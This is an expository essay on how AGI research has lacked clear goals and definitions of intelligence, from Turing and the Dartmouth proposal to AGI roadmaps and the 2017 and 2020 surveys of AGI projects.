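# Unstated goals and changing definitions of intelligence in AGI research

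## What is a research goal, and what does a definition of intelligence do for one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) meant to work across a wide range of tasks and domains. Narrow AI does one task or a small set of them. *Artificial Intelligence from Idea to Implementation* (2024) gives programs that play chess or Go as examples. Researchers have never agreed on a definition of AGI, or of intelligence itself, yet companies such as OpenAI present AGI as the ultimate goal of AI research. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* noted that claims of having reached AGI are growing more common, even though there is no agreement on what AGI is.

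Arseny Moskvichev, an engineer at the chipmaker AMD and a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that "we don’t know what we want." He thinks this leaves researchers with no roadmap to AGI and no reliable way to recognise it when it arrives. A research goal ought to help with both by giving the people building a system grounds for choosing one design over another, and giving everyone else grounds for judging whether they have finished.

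### Purpose, goal, criterion and benchmark

A project's purpose is the reason for pursuing its goal. Suppose a laboratory states on its website that it will "build intelligent machines for the good of humanity". Its purpose is "for the good of humanity". Another laboratory might do the same work for knowledge or for profit.

A research goal states what a project is trying to build or explain, precisely enough to guide design. "Intelligent machines" is too vague to serve as one. One engineer might take it to mean a simulated brain, another a program that passes medical examinations, and another a robot that can fold laundry in any house. If a lab's website gives this as its goal, all three can cite it, but it doesn't help the lab decide which work should get the computers.

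Suppose the laboratory now commits to a program that learns an unfamiliar board game from the written rules, about as fast as an adult beginner. This goal is modest, but it constrains the research. Built-in chess knowledge doesn't help, the program has to read rules, and speed of learning matters more than final strength. The laboratory can then name a success criterion, the observable result that would show it has reached the goal, and choose a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems.

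| | What the website offers | What the laboratory could write instead |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "The good of humanity" | Cheaper teaching software for schools |
| Research goal | "Intelligent machines" | A program that learns an unfamiliar board game from its rules as fast as an adult beginner |
| Success criterion | Nothing | After 20 hours of practice, it beats half of a group of volunteers with the same 20 hours, at games that outsiders invented after the code was final |
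| Benchmark | Nothing | 60 published games, one point for each win against a standard opponent |

The program might satisfy one of these without satisfying the others. It might top the benchmark because the engineers tuned it on those sixty games, then fail at newly invented ones. It might meet the criterion without showing that it had met the goal, if the outsiders happened to invent sixty variants of draughts. Or it might meet the goal and never reach a school. Better testing would expose the first two failures but not the third, which is a failure of purpose and wouldn't show up in any game score.

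Some funders require researchers to state a project's goal separately from its importance and its tests of success. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, evaluates every proposed programme using eight questions called the *Heilmeier Catechism*. One is "What are you trying to do?", which must be answered without jargon. "Who cares?" is a separate question, as is what mid-term and final "exams" will check for success. George Heilmeier, who wrote the questions, ran DARPA in the mid-1970s. In a 2007 interview for the agency, he recalled that AI had the right name and the right "bumper sticker", but that its researchers expected money without proposals. He gave them problems with clearer tests of success: identifying which operator was tapping out a Morse message, and spotting a submarine in the wiggly lines of an acoustic recording, as a few Navy specialists could do by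 eye.

This account is one side's recollection of a dispute from thirty years earlier. *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (Minsky and Papert, 1970) opens with a chapter headed "Objectives and Strategy", so at least one leading laboratory had put its aims in writing for the agency before Heilmeier arrived. The Morse problem gave the researchers a narrower goal that they could meet or fail to meet, but it did not clarify what AI was for in general, and the agency continued to fund basic research alongside it.

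Descriptions of the whole field also mix purposes with goals. *A clarification of misconceptions, myths and desired status of artificial intelligence* (2020) quotes a statement that makes smarter machines the "primary goal" of AI. The statement lists understanding intelligence and making machines more useful as "secondary goals", but also labels each of them a "purpose". The difference matters when judging a machine. A chess program that wins by checking millions of positions may please someone who wants a strong opponent but disappoint someone who hoped to learn how people think.

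Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) distinguish scientific, engineering and societal goals in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. A scientific goal is to explain something or test a hypothesis, and an engineering goal is to make something work. Their societal goals are close to what "purpose" means here. They argue that AI papers often blur the first two, so that a good score is treated as a scientific finding even though nobody said beforehand which hypothesis it would support or refute.

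### Dictionary definitions and working definitions

If a research goal includes the word "intelligent", someone has to define it. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University who works on AGI, distinguishes two kinds of definition. A dictionary definition describes how people commonly use a word, which surveys can establish. A working definition is prescriptive. A researcher or team adopts it to set a project's objective, and it may depart from common usage.

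Aalto University's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* quotes a Merriam-Webster entry that shows why the first kind makes a poor objective. The entry defines intelligence, in part, as the ability "to learn or understand or to deal with new or trying situations". Each "or" is accurate as a description of English, since people use the word for all of these abilities. But an engineer who used the entry as a specification could satisfy it with a system that learns but fails in any new situation, or with one that handles new situations well but never learns.

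Wang thinks it is easy to give the dictionary definition of AI as a field, which is "nothing but what the AI researchers have been doing". This definition helps a journal reviewer decide whether a submission is within the journal's scope, because the reviewer can compare it with earlier work. *AI as IA* (2025) records a similar usage, in which "AI" means the research programme that began in the 1950s and now also a set of methods, including machine learning, search, logic programming and control engineering. People also use many of these methods outside AI research.

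Wang writes that using "what the AI researchers have been doing" as a working definition would lead a project "into chaos". Techniques that have been called AI, such as theorem proving, expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) and neural networks, rest on different theoretical foundations and suit different problems, so the definition does not tell a team what to build. It also describes work that already exists, while a research goal describes something that does not exist yet. And anything a team of AI researchers did would satisfy it, so they could never discover that they had failed.

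Official definitions can have the same weakness. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) adopted the view of AI as a branch of computer science that studies intelligence "by synthesizing intelligence". This roughly identifies the academic field, but a laboratory could not use it to decide what to synthesise, because it leaves "intelligence" undefined.

Wang judges working definitions by a standard from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who in 1950 set four requirements for a scientific definition of probability before offering one.

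- Similarity to common usage. A definition of intelligence that ordinary human beings fail is about something else, and so is one that counts a program for sorting lists. It must also leave room for animals and machines, or "intelligence" and "human intelligence" become the same concept.
- Exactness. The definition should decide cases, or fix degrees, without leaning on equally vague words such as "mind" or "thinking".
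- Fruitfulness. It should guide the work, above all by separating the features of human intelligence that a machine needs from those the builders can leave out.
- Simplicity, which Wang values because simpler concepts are easier to use.

Fruitfulness distinguishes a working definition from a dictionary one. The requirements conflict, and researchers weigh them differently, so Wang expects a compromise and asks only for the best available candidate. The board-game laboratory could define intelligence as learning games from rules. This definition would do well on exactness and simplicity but badly on similarity, since people also call someone intelligent for diagnosing a faulty engine or handling a difficult meeting. The laboratory would be wiser to keep its goal and stop claiming that the goal defines intelligence. Wang proposes the definition "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources"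 and sorts its rivals into five kinds, according to which aspect of the human mind a machine should resemble.

### The definition in a project's choices

Many researchers regard debating the definition of intelligence as a waste of time. Wang concedes that physics and chemistry found their boundaries gradually, and that nobody can stop work until a whole community agrees on a word, but argues that anyone who claims to be doing AI already has a working definition. Some people think theirs through and state it, while others accept one without saying so, and it shows in their choice of research goal, approach and evaluation standard.

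An observer of the invented laboratory could infer what its engineers mean by intelligence from how they judge their program, whatever the website says. Engineers who check how closely the program's internal activity matches recordings from human brains are treating intelligence as resemblance to a brain, while those who publish examination results are treating it as the ability to solve examination problems. A laboratory with one team of each sort will have trouble merging their work, because a shortcut that raises the examination score may destroy the resemblance to a brain. Wang describes such a "conflict of ideals" within single projects and thinks no technical solution can repair it when the two interpretations are incompatible. In Wang's view, a project may pursue more than one objective, but one has to be primary.

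The claim is more convincing as advice on how to read a project than as a fact about every researcher. If any choice counts as a sign of a definition, no researcher could lack one, and no survey could disprove the claim. The same choice can also have different explanations. The engineers may have picked examinations because they believe that intelligence is problem-solving, or because examinations are easy to mark. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call it a "goal lottery" when luck or incentives lead researchers to adopt a goal that its merits do not justify. Such a choice may reflect a laboratory's funding more than its concept of intelligence. A laboratory whose definition is only implied can also deny having meant it when the results disappoint.

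Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin objected to a different part of Wang's argument. In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (2020), he denied that research is misguided merely because it isn't tied to one definition, and held that the field needs many working definitions, which will change over time. His point is about the field as a whole, which can use many definitions and still include projects whose researchers need to know which one they are using.

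### From a concept to a number

A definition of intelligence is not enough to measure it. Turning a concept into something people can measure is called operationalisation, and social scientists, who have long had to measure concepts such as ideology and democracy, have worked out its parts. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a four-level scheme from social science to AI. The first level, the "background concept", is the full range of meanings that people attach to a word. The second, the "systematized concept", is one explicit definition, tied to things an observer could see. The third level is the measuring instruments, such as instructions for human judges or scoring rules, and the fourth is the measurements. The paper uses "operationalization" only for the move from the explicit definition to the instruments.

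Their worked example is text that demeans social groups. The researchers first choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Then they look for visible signs of demeaning text, and find in earlier research that writers often equate a group with an animal, an object or a disease. They decide to count each such pattern in a system's output and add up the counts. These steps are all part of the definition. The researchers then choose who will count (linguists, members of the groups or cheaper online workers), write guidelines with examples, train the judges and collect a sample of outputs.

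The order lets people argue about the concept, such as whether slurs belong on the list of patterns, separately from the instrument, such as whether the judges counted correctly. A member of one of the groups can answer the question about slurs without knowing any machine learning. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, an earlier version of the paper, Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024) observed that machine-learning researchers appear to go straight from the background concept to the instrument, with little or no explicit definition in between.

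That jump is one way a project acquires the unannounced definition that Wang describes. The imaginary laboratory says "intelligence", downloads a benchmark of sixty games and starts reporting scores. Somebody, perhaps whoever compiled the games years ago for another reason, has now decided what intelligence means in that laboratory. Wang's later paper, *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), argues that a property must be clearly defined before it can be compared or measured, and that researchers lack such a definition for intelligence.

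### Missing, vague and shifting goals

A project can fall short of having a usable research goal in at least three ways, and they call for different evidence.

A project may state no goal at all. Without "build intelligent machines", the laboratory's sentence would mention only the good of humanity, a purpose that a hospital or a waterworks could share. To show that a project has no stated goal, someone has to read what it has published and find none. Good benchmark scores don't substitute for a stated goal, because they measure how well a system did on the tasks without explaining why those tasks mattered.

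It may state a goal vaguely, as the laboratory's full sentence does. If two competent people examine a finished machine thoroughly and still disagree about whether it meets the stated goal, the statement is too vague. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of AI, asked experts about a principle that makes "beneficial" intelligence the aim of AI research. In its *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the philosopher Patrick Lin broadly supported this goal but found "beneficial" unclear, since it means different things to different people. The principle left both the purpose and the kind of machine undefined. Readers are less likely to notice that a goal is vague than that it is missing, because a vague goal still gives them a sentence to agree with. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the result an "illusion of consensus", in which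 people who share the term AGI assume that they also share an aim.

A goal may also change without notice. A laboratory might promise a program that learns unfamiliar games from their rules, then three years later celebrate a chess victory by a program that learned from millions of recorded chess games. Revising a goal is ordinary, and Wallach and colleagues expect researchers to adjust a definition when it proves too costly or impractical to measure. But if the laboratory doesn't announce the change, outsiders will think the chess victory fulfills the original promise.

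OpenAI's public definition of AGI, from 2018, describes systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". According to press reports that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite, OpenAI and Microsoft later signed an agreement under which OpenAI achieves AGI only when it develops systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this "a stark departure" from the public definition. It is less certain that OpenAI changed its research goal, because the company had not withdrawn the earlier wording, and the profit threshold reads more like a second success criterion for use between the two firms. But the effect was much the same for anyone who had only the public definition, because they had no way of knowing that a different test was in force.

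## What did the founders of AI and AGI research say they were trying to build?

The people who founded AI research in the 1950s said openly that they wanted to build machines that could do what human minds do. They said much less about what result would show they had succeeded.

### Turing's game

The mathematician Alan Turing gave the most exact test of the period, although he was not proposing a project. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because settling the question by how people commonly use the word "think" would reduce it to a Gallup poll. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would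 go wrong as often as before.

Anyone could run this game and count the mistakes, but the pass mark is less clear because Turing gave two. The first requires the machine to fool the interrogator as often as the man did. Later in the paper, he forecast that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. If men fool interrogators 45 per cent of the time, a machine that fools them 30 per cent of the time fulfils the forecast but fails the original comparison.

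Turing did not offer the game as a definition of thinking either. He granted that a machine might think very differently from a person and so lose, and he called this objection "a very strong one". He answered that nobody need worry about it if a machine did play well. Winning would therefore be evidence of thinking, but losing would show very little, and a laboratory could build a thinking machine without ever reaching Turing's target. AI researchers mostly ignored the game in their daily work and later set it aside as a criterion.

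### The Dartmouth proposal

In 1955, John McCarthy of Dartmouth, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 for the project that gave the field its name. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* described a two-month study by ten men at Dartmouth College in 1956. It started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can ...".

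The 1955 Dartmouth proposal listed four aims: to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. The proposers expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these in a single summer. These aims were explicit, but the Rockefeller Foundation would have had difficulty judging afterwards whether its money had produced such an advance. A program that puts words in grammatical order uses language, and so does one that can argue a lawsuit. The proposal did not specify which was meant, or how much of an advance would be significant.

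In a passage on the theory of computation, the 1955 Dartmouth proposal called a problem well defined if a machine can test whether a proposed answer is valid. The proposal offered no such test for intelligence, so by its own standard the problem of AI was not well defined.

The plans that the four men attached for their own work were more concrete, but they had different aims. Shannon wanted to study how to compute reliably with unreliable parts, and how model brains might adapt to very simple environments. Minsky described a machine that would build an internal model of its surroundings and try out solutions there before acting. Rochester asked how a machine could show originality, and suspected that the answer was well-guided randomness. McCarthy hoped to design an artificial language in which a computer could make conjectures and refer to its own progress. Each plan was specific enough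 to start work on, but success at one would not have counted as success at the others. The vagueness of the overall conjecture was understandable in a proposal for a summer of research on a subject that barely existed, but it mattered more once the conjecture became the aim of a whole field.

### Definitions from McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon

Writers often credit the proposal with a definition that comes from a mailing list the organisers drew up after the summer. It describes the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent "if a human were so behaving". Minsky's version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* sets beside McCarthy's, was to make machines do things that "would require intelligence if done by men". Both definitions depend on how people judge each other, and those judgements don't transfer well to machines.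 For example, people would call someone intelligent for multiplying two ten-digit numbers in their head, but a pocket calculator can do the same.

McCarthy (1971), in *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Intelligence*, wrote that outsiders often asked which formal definition of intelligence the field used, and answered, "Unfortunately, we don't have one". He thought the informal definition was good enough for the short run, since machines could not yet solve many problems that clearly took intelligence in people. He hoped that a theory of intelligence would eventually give the word a technical meaning, though nobody had yet produced a theory that many researchers took seriously. He also warned against using a single ability in place of a definition. Psychologists had treated maze learning as the mark of intelligence in rats, but a simple program could run a maze better than any rat or human,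 and nobody would think it especially clever.

The position had changed little thirty-six years later. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He answered "Not yet" to the question of whether there was a solid definition that did not depend on human intelligence. He still gave human-level ability as the ultimate aim of AI, but added that many people in particular research areas were much less ambitious.

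Minsky wrote in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey he submitted in 1960, that there was no generally accepted theory of intelligence and that asking what it "really is" was more of an "esthetic question" than a technical one. He divided the field into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction, and assumed for most of the survey that each problem came with a systematic way to decide when a solution was acceptable. Theorem proving and board games fit that assumption. Researchers could tell whether a program had proved a theorem, but they had no agreed way to tell whether the proof brought them closer to an intelligent machine.

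Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who worked at what became Carnegie Mellon University, made the boldest claim of the founders and tried hardest to state it exactly. Their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), proposed that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for "general intelligent action". A physical symbol system is a machine, such as a digital computer, that stores structures of symbols and changes them by rules. Serendip Studio's *Physical Symbol System Hypothesis* reproduces a passage that explains the two conditions. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organised to exhibit general intelligence.

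This is a scientific hypothesis, but its claim of necessity is easier to refute than its claim of sufficiency. One generally intelligent thing that does not work on symbols would refute necessity, but no failed program could refute sufficiency, since a better way of organising the machine might always exist. Testing either claim also requires an observer to recognise general intelligence. Newell and Simon described it as having the same scope as human action, with behaviour that suits the system's ends and adapts to its environment "within some limits of speed and complexity", though they did not specify those limits.

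Newell and Simon were more precise about single problems. A symbol system solves a problem by generating possible solutions until one passes a test, and they held that the system is intelligent to the extent that it generates good candidates early. On this view, intelligence is "making wise choices of what to do next" with limited resources. This gives a reason to prefer a program that finds a proof on its fortieth attempt over one that finds it on its four-thousandth. But it doesn't provide a way to weigh skill at proofs against skill at chess, and what counts as "general" intelligence depends on that comparison.

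### The retreat to narrower problems

Newell and Simon had already tried to build a general program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they began with the programmer J. C. Shaw in the late 1950s. Minsky's survey describes how GPS solves a logic exercise, turning "S and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and S". GPS compares the two expressions and finds S on the wrong side. It looks up this kind of difference in a table, finds a rule for swapping the two sides of an "and", and applies it. It compares the expressions again, finds "implies" where it needs "or", and looks up a rule for that. Swapping P and Q inside the brackets completes the solution.

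The procedure of comparing, looking up and applying works for any problem that someone can express in this form, but people had to write the table's entries for each kind of problem. Minsky observed that success would depend on how specific those entries could be. The designers proposed that GPS should work out its own tables, which would have brought it much closer to being the general problem solver it was named as. The program they delivered solved logic exercises and puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi after people had prepared each one for it.

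In his 1976 essay "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized the name of the General Problem Solver (GPS) as a "wishful mnemonic", a name that credits a program with the ability its author hopes it has. A programmer who calls a routine UNDERSTAND, for example, may soon believe that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still tell what it was supposed to do. He thought GPS should have been called "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher", which would have caused less excitement. His complaint is relevant to missing success criteria because researchers who call a program a General Problem Solver are claiming a result that nobody has checked.

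McCarthy similarly complained about a "look ma, no hands" school of research, whose members wrote a program and reported how well it did, but explained little that others could use. The results he listed were very uneven. A program played the board game kalah better than any human, and another drew some games of checkers with the US champion until he learned how it played. The best chess program played like a middling amateur, and the best Go program could not beat a novice. Programs for proving theorems had been "extremely disappointing". Forecasts went well beyond these results. In 1970, according to Scientific American, Minsky predicted machines that would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". He later said that the magazine that printed the forecast had misquoted him.

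Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI research. He reported in 1973 that no part of it had "produced the major impact that was then promised". He sorted the work by purpose. Advanced automation served industry, computer models of the brain served biology, and the building of general-purpose robots was supposed to connect the two, which Lighthill thought it had failed to do. Most British universities lost their support for AI research in the years that followed. McCarthy replied in a review that the report had overlooked the study of problem-solving for its own sake, whether in people, animals or machines. The two men disagreed about results and, more basically, about the purpose of the research, so they would not have judged its success by the same criterion.

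Two large government programmes of the 1980s tried to be more definite. Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982, with a ten-year plan for computers that would converse in ordinary language and reason from large stores of knowledge. The project also had a speed target of between 100 million and a billion logical inferences per second. By the end, its engineers had built parallel computers that came near the lower figure, along with the software to run them, but no machine that could converse in ordinary language. The speed target proved easier than the broader goal, and approaching it did little to advance that goal.

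DARPA answered in 1983 with the Strategic Computing program, planning to spend about a billion dollars over ten years. It promised machine intelligence in the form of three military products: a vehicle that drove itself, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The vehicle followed roads slowly in tests, and the agency gave up on it before the decade ended. None of the three became the dependable general technology that the plan had described. But officials later said that a DARPA-funded logistics planner, which the army used in the Gulf War of 1991, had repaid the agency's whole investment in AI. The spending may therefore have succeeded as a way of getting useful software, even though it did not lead to machine intelligence.

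Most researchers changed direction without a failed programme to prompt them. Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described how the field gradually turned to "special, practical, and manageable problems" after years of hype and failed predictions, and was left without a common goal or a shared theoretical foundation. Many saw this as a sign of maturity, though some thought it was a mistake.

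Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig took the favourable view in their standard textbook, one edition of which calls the period from 1987 "AI becomes a science". Researchers had begun to build on existing theories instead of inventing new ones, to support their claims with theorems or careful experiments, and to work on real applications rather than toy examples. In speech recognition, for instance, they replaced various improvised methods with statistical models trained on large collections of recordings. Minsky took the opposite view and told an audience in 2003 that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s". He thought researchers had abandoned the hard problem, common-sense reasoning, for specialised programs and small robots.

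Both judgements can be right, since the textbook praises the methods and Minsky criticised the aim. A researcher can get much better at showing that a speech recogniser works without getting any better at explaining what it contributes to a thinking machine. The charge that the narrow work was wasted is weaker. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time and is now a professor at the Hertie School, pointed out to Scientific American that many narrow goals, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped to advance machine intelligence.

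### A new name for the old aim

Around the turn of the century, a small group of researchers set out to recover AI's original ambition. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the popularity of their term, "artificial general intelligence", to frustration with projects like IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Mark Gubrud had already used the term in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, but his paper did not start a research field.

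In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Wang (2007) dates the field from a book of the same name. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin began compiling the book in 2001 and published it in 2006, the year about 40 researchers met for a workshop. The group started conferences in 2008 and a journal in 2009 because mainstream AI researchers did not accept its outlook. Many members saw AGI as the original AI, with a "G" added to distinguish it from the specialised work that had taken over the name. But Bryson heard the term as "a pejorative" that divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and everyone else.

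The members shared a complaint, and they agreed that researchers should study intelligence as a whole and that it should apply to many kinds of situation. But they had no common definition, and Wang records that they did not even agree on what "general" meant. It could mean that a system solves every problem that humans can solve, or every problem that a computer could solve in principle. Wang's own reading was weaker, that a system can attempt any problem that someone can describe to it, but may fail. A system that was general in Wang's sense might look hopeless by the first definition. Under the new name, the members took up the ambition of 1955 again, still without a test for it.

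### Attempts to state the goal

Waser (2009), in *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, observed that AGI had no agreed definition but that everyone expected to recognise it when it appeared. He thought this confidence was misplaced, because researchers disagreed about examples ranging from exact simulations of a human brain to systems of unlimited ability. Some had even argued about whether particular human beings were generally intelligent. Waser held that the lack of a definition seriously hampered the design, development, evaluation and discussion of systems. He therefore proposed a goal and rigorously defined one class of architecture that would meet it, towards which several active projects seemed to be converging. This gave other researchers a specific proposal to accept or reject, but those building other kinds of system had an obvious reason to reject it.

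Brandon Rohrer of Sandia National Laboratories wanted to avoid committing to one kind of design. In *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark* (2010), he wrote that people sometimes asked AGI researchers "What are you trying to do?" and how they would know when they had done it. DARPA also asks the first question of every proposed programme. Rohrer admitted that, as a community, "we don't yet know". He hoped that choosing a benchmark would help produce an answer, and he set out seven criteria for a good one.

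- Fitness. A good score should mean that the system solves the right problem. Rohrer imagined a company that cares about safety and measures it by counting reported injuries. It could get a perfect score by having nobody do any work.
- Breadth. The benchmark should require many kinds of problem-solving without built-in knowledge of each, because human-level skill at chess or medical diagnosis had not carried over to other tasks.
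- Specificity. The result should be a number. Turing's game gives only a pass or a fail, which is little help in comparing systems that are all far from passing.
- Low cost. Testing should not use up too much time, money or power. A competition can spread the expense over many entrants.
- Simplicity. Someone with a high-school education should be able to understand what the benchmark measures, which would help with funders and newspapers.
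- Range. It should give meaningful results for very crude systems and for ones that surpass people.
- Task focus. It should reward what a system does, whether the system uses neural networks, logic or anything else, and whether or not it resembles a brain.

Fitness is the hardest criterion to meet, because a benchmark can't reflect a community's goals until the community has agreed on them, and Rohrer acknowledged that AGI researchers had not. He suggested that they might choose a benchmark first and let the final goal emerge as everyone worked to raise their scores. This would spare them an argument about what to build in fifty years' time, but his own example shows the risk. A company that let its goal emerge from the injury count would end up with healthy employees and no products. Rohrer accepted that the approach would require a lot of confidence in the benchmark. In his introduction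 he promised a benchmark that met the criteria, but he proposed only the criteria, which he offered as a "straw man" for others to improve.

The largest effort came out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and ten colleagues (2012) wanted a roadmap that many research groups could share. They reported that they had neither a well-defined starting point nor an agreed target when they began, and said the same difficulty had recurred throughout the history of AI.

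They took their target from a statement by Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI. Nilsson had argued in 2005 that real human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. He wanted researchers to get there by building general systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than by automating the jobs one at a time. Without the requirement to learn, narrow AI could meet the criterion, because a large enough collection of specialised programs could also take over most paid work.

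The authors then adopted, with small changes, a list by the researchers John Laird and Robert Wray of eight characteristics for test environments, tasks and systems, and twelve requirements for a system's design. The environment should be complex and changing, for example, and a new task should not force programmers to rewrite the system. They drew a map of human development with two axes. One followed Jean Piaget's stages of childhood reasoning, and the other followed Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from the people and culture around them. On this map they placed seven milestones:

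- learning to play unfamiliar video games
- taking part in a preschool, as a robot or in a virtual world
- working through the reading curriculum of a grade school
- understanding stories and scenes well enough to retell them in another form
- attending a high-school class through a virtual character
- entering a stranger's house and making coffee, a test that they took from a remark by Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple
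- Nilsson's goal of learning human jobs, at the far end.

These tests are far more concrete than the aims of 1955. The coffee test requires the robot to find the kitchen, work with whatever equipment is there and serve the coffee in another room. The householder may answer questions but may not physically help. Anyone watching could tell whether the robot had succeeded.

Adams and colleagues could not agree on the order in which to develop abilities. Researchers who worked with robots or neural networks generally wanted to start with perception and movement, then add language and reasoning. Those who worked with logic preferred the reverse. Any fixed order would have favoured one group, so they left the abilities unordered and said that this kept the roadmap open to every approach. They declined to turn it into a competition for the same reason. Leaving the order open was a sensible way to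 keep twelve people on one paper, but it meant that a laboratory could not use the roadmap to decide what to work on next.

They did not agree on a definition of general intelligence either, and reported that AGI researchers had no consensus on one. Instead they offered a rough gauge based on 14 broad areas of human competence, from perception and memory to social interaction, each with several subdivisions. A system that did well on tasks covering half of these areas, in several of the scenarios, would justify a claim of very substantial progress, and one that covered 90 per cent would be "almost there". They also thought the list was probably neither necessary nor sufficient for general intelligence. A machine could then score 90 per cent and still lack something essential, while a generally intelligent machine of an unfamiliar kind could score badly, as Turing had feared with his game.

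## How many AGI projects leave their goal unstated, and why?

Two surveys by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies threats to human civilisation, come closest to counting the AGI projects with no stated goal. In the later survey, from 2020, the researchers could not identify a stated goal for a quarter of the active projects. But by "goal" they meant the reason for wanting AGI, which people can give without saying what they are trying to build.

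### What the surveys counted

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 active projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72, partly because the researchers searched more widely. They checked earlier surveys, the AGI field's own journal and conference proceedings, and the results of keyword searches on Google. They also searched two sites that Baum had not used, Crunchbase (a directory of companies) and GitHub (where programmers share code), which supplied 25 of the 39 projects that were new to the survey. A project counted as active if it had a visible update, such as a paper or a blog post, from the previous three years. There were too many projects working only on deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots, to review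 one by one, so the researchers included only those run by people who explicitly said they were trying to build AGI.

Fitzgerald and colleagues then sorted each project's stated goals into six categories. Humanitarian projects aim to benefit humanity, for example by reducing poverty or disease. Intellectualist projects pursue AGI for knowledge or as an intellectual achievement in itself. Transhumanist projects aim to benefit advanced biological or mechanical beings, which may include the AGI. The remaining categories were profit, animal welfare and the good of natural ecosystems. They counted only explicit statements by a project or its members, and a project could have several goals. They also applied these rules to the 45 projects from the first survey and to a longer list of 70 that they now knew had been active in 2017.

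| Stated goal | 2017, first survey (45 projects) | 2017, with later finds (70 projects) | 2020 (72 projects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Intellectualist | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Transhumanist | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Profit | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Ecosystems | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Animal welfare | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Unspecified | 10 | 17 | 18 |

The unspecified projects make up 22, 24 and 25 per cent of the three lists, so the wider search barely changed their share.

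Counting only explicit statements may understate how many projects seek profit. Companies ran 45 of the 72 projects, but only three projects gave profit as a goal, and three corporate projects expressly rejected it. Fitzgerald and colleagues suspected that more projects sought profit than admitted it. Of the 45 corporate projects, 26 stated humanitarian goals, while 12 of the 15 academic projects stated intellectual ones. People may therefore be publishing the goals that suit their kind of institution.

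### Purposes and research goals

All six categories are purposes, so a project with a clear technical aim could still be listed as "unspecified". The founder of AGI Brain, a small project in Iran, wanted to build "a thinking machine that can perform any intellectual task that a human being can". Patrick Hammer of Temple University had one of the more exact aims in the survey. He wanted an agent that starts with no knowledge and organises what it senses efficiently enough to control autonomous systems. Fitzgerald and colleagues listed both projects' goals as unspecified because neither founder had said what the machine was for.

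A project can also say why its work is supposed to matter without saying what it will build. The Apollo Program for AGI, a project of the company Montréal AI, is classified as having two goals, humanitarian and intellectualist. Its founders promised to "pioneer the general-purpose technology, the holy grail of AI", to solve "planetary-scale challenges" and to begin an era of superhuman discoveries.

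The figure of 18 could therefore be too high or too low as a count of projects with no stated research goal. Fitzgerald and colleagues published their notes and references for every project, so someone could recode all 72 by research goal. The stated purposes were also fairly vague. Fitzgerald and colleagues pointed out that one humanitarian project might seek prosperity and another freedom or happiness.

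Fitzgerald and colleagues separately listed another 39 projects that described themselves with terms such as "AGI" or "superintelligence" but had little or no visible AGI work. Most were small companies with a profile on Crunchbase or GitHub. Some may have been working in private. Others may have used the terms to attract attention, for instance from search engines, which led the researchers to suggest that people see AGI as "a valuable brand". They did not code goals for these projects, so the 39 should not be added to the 18.

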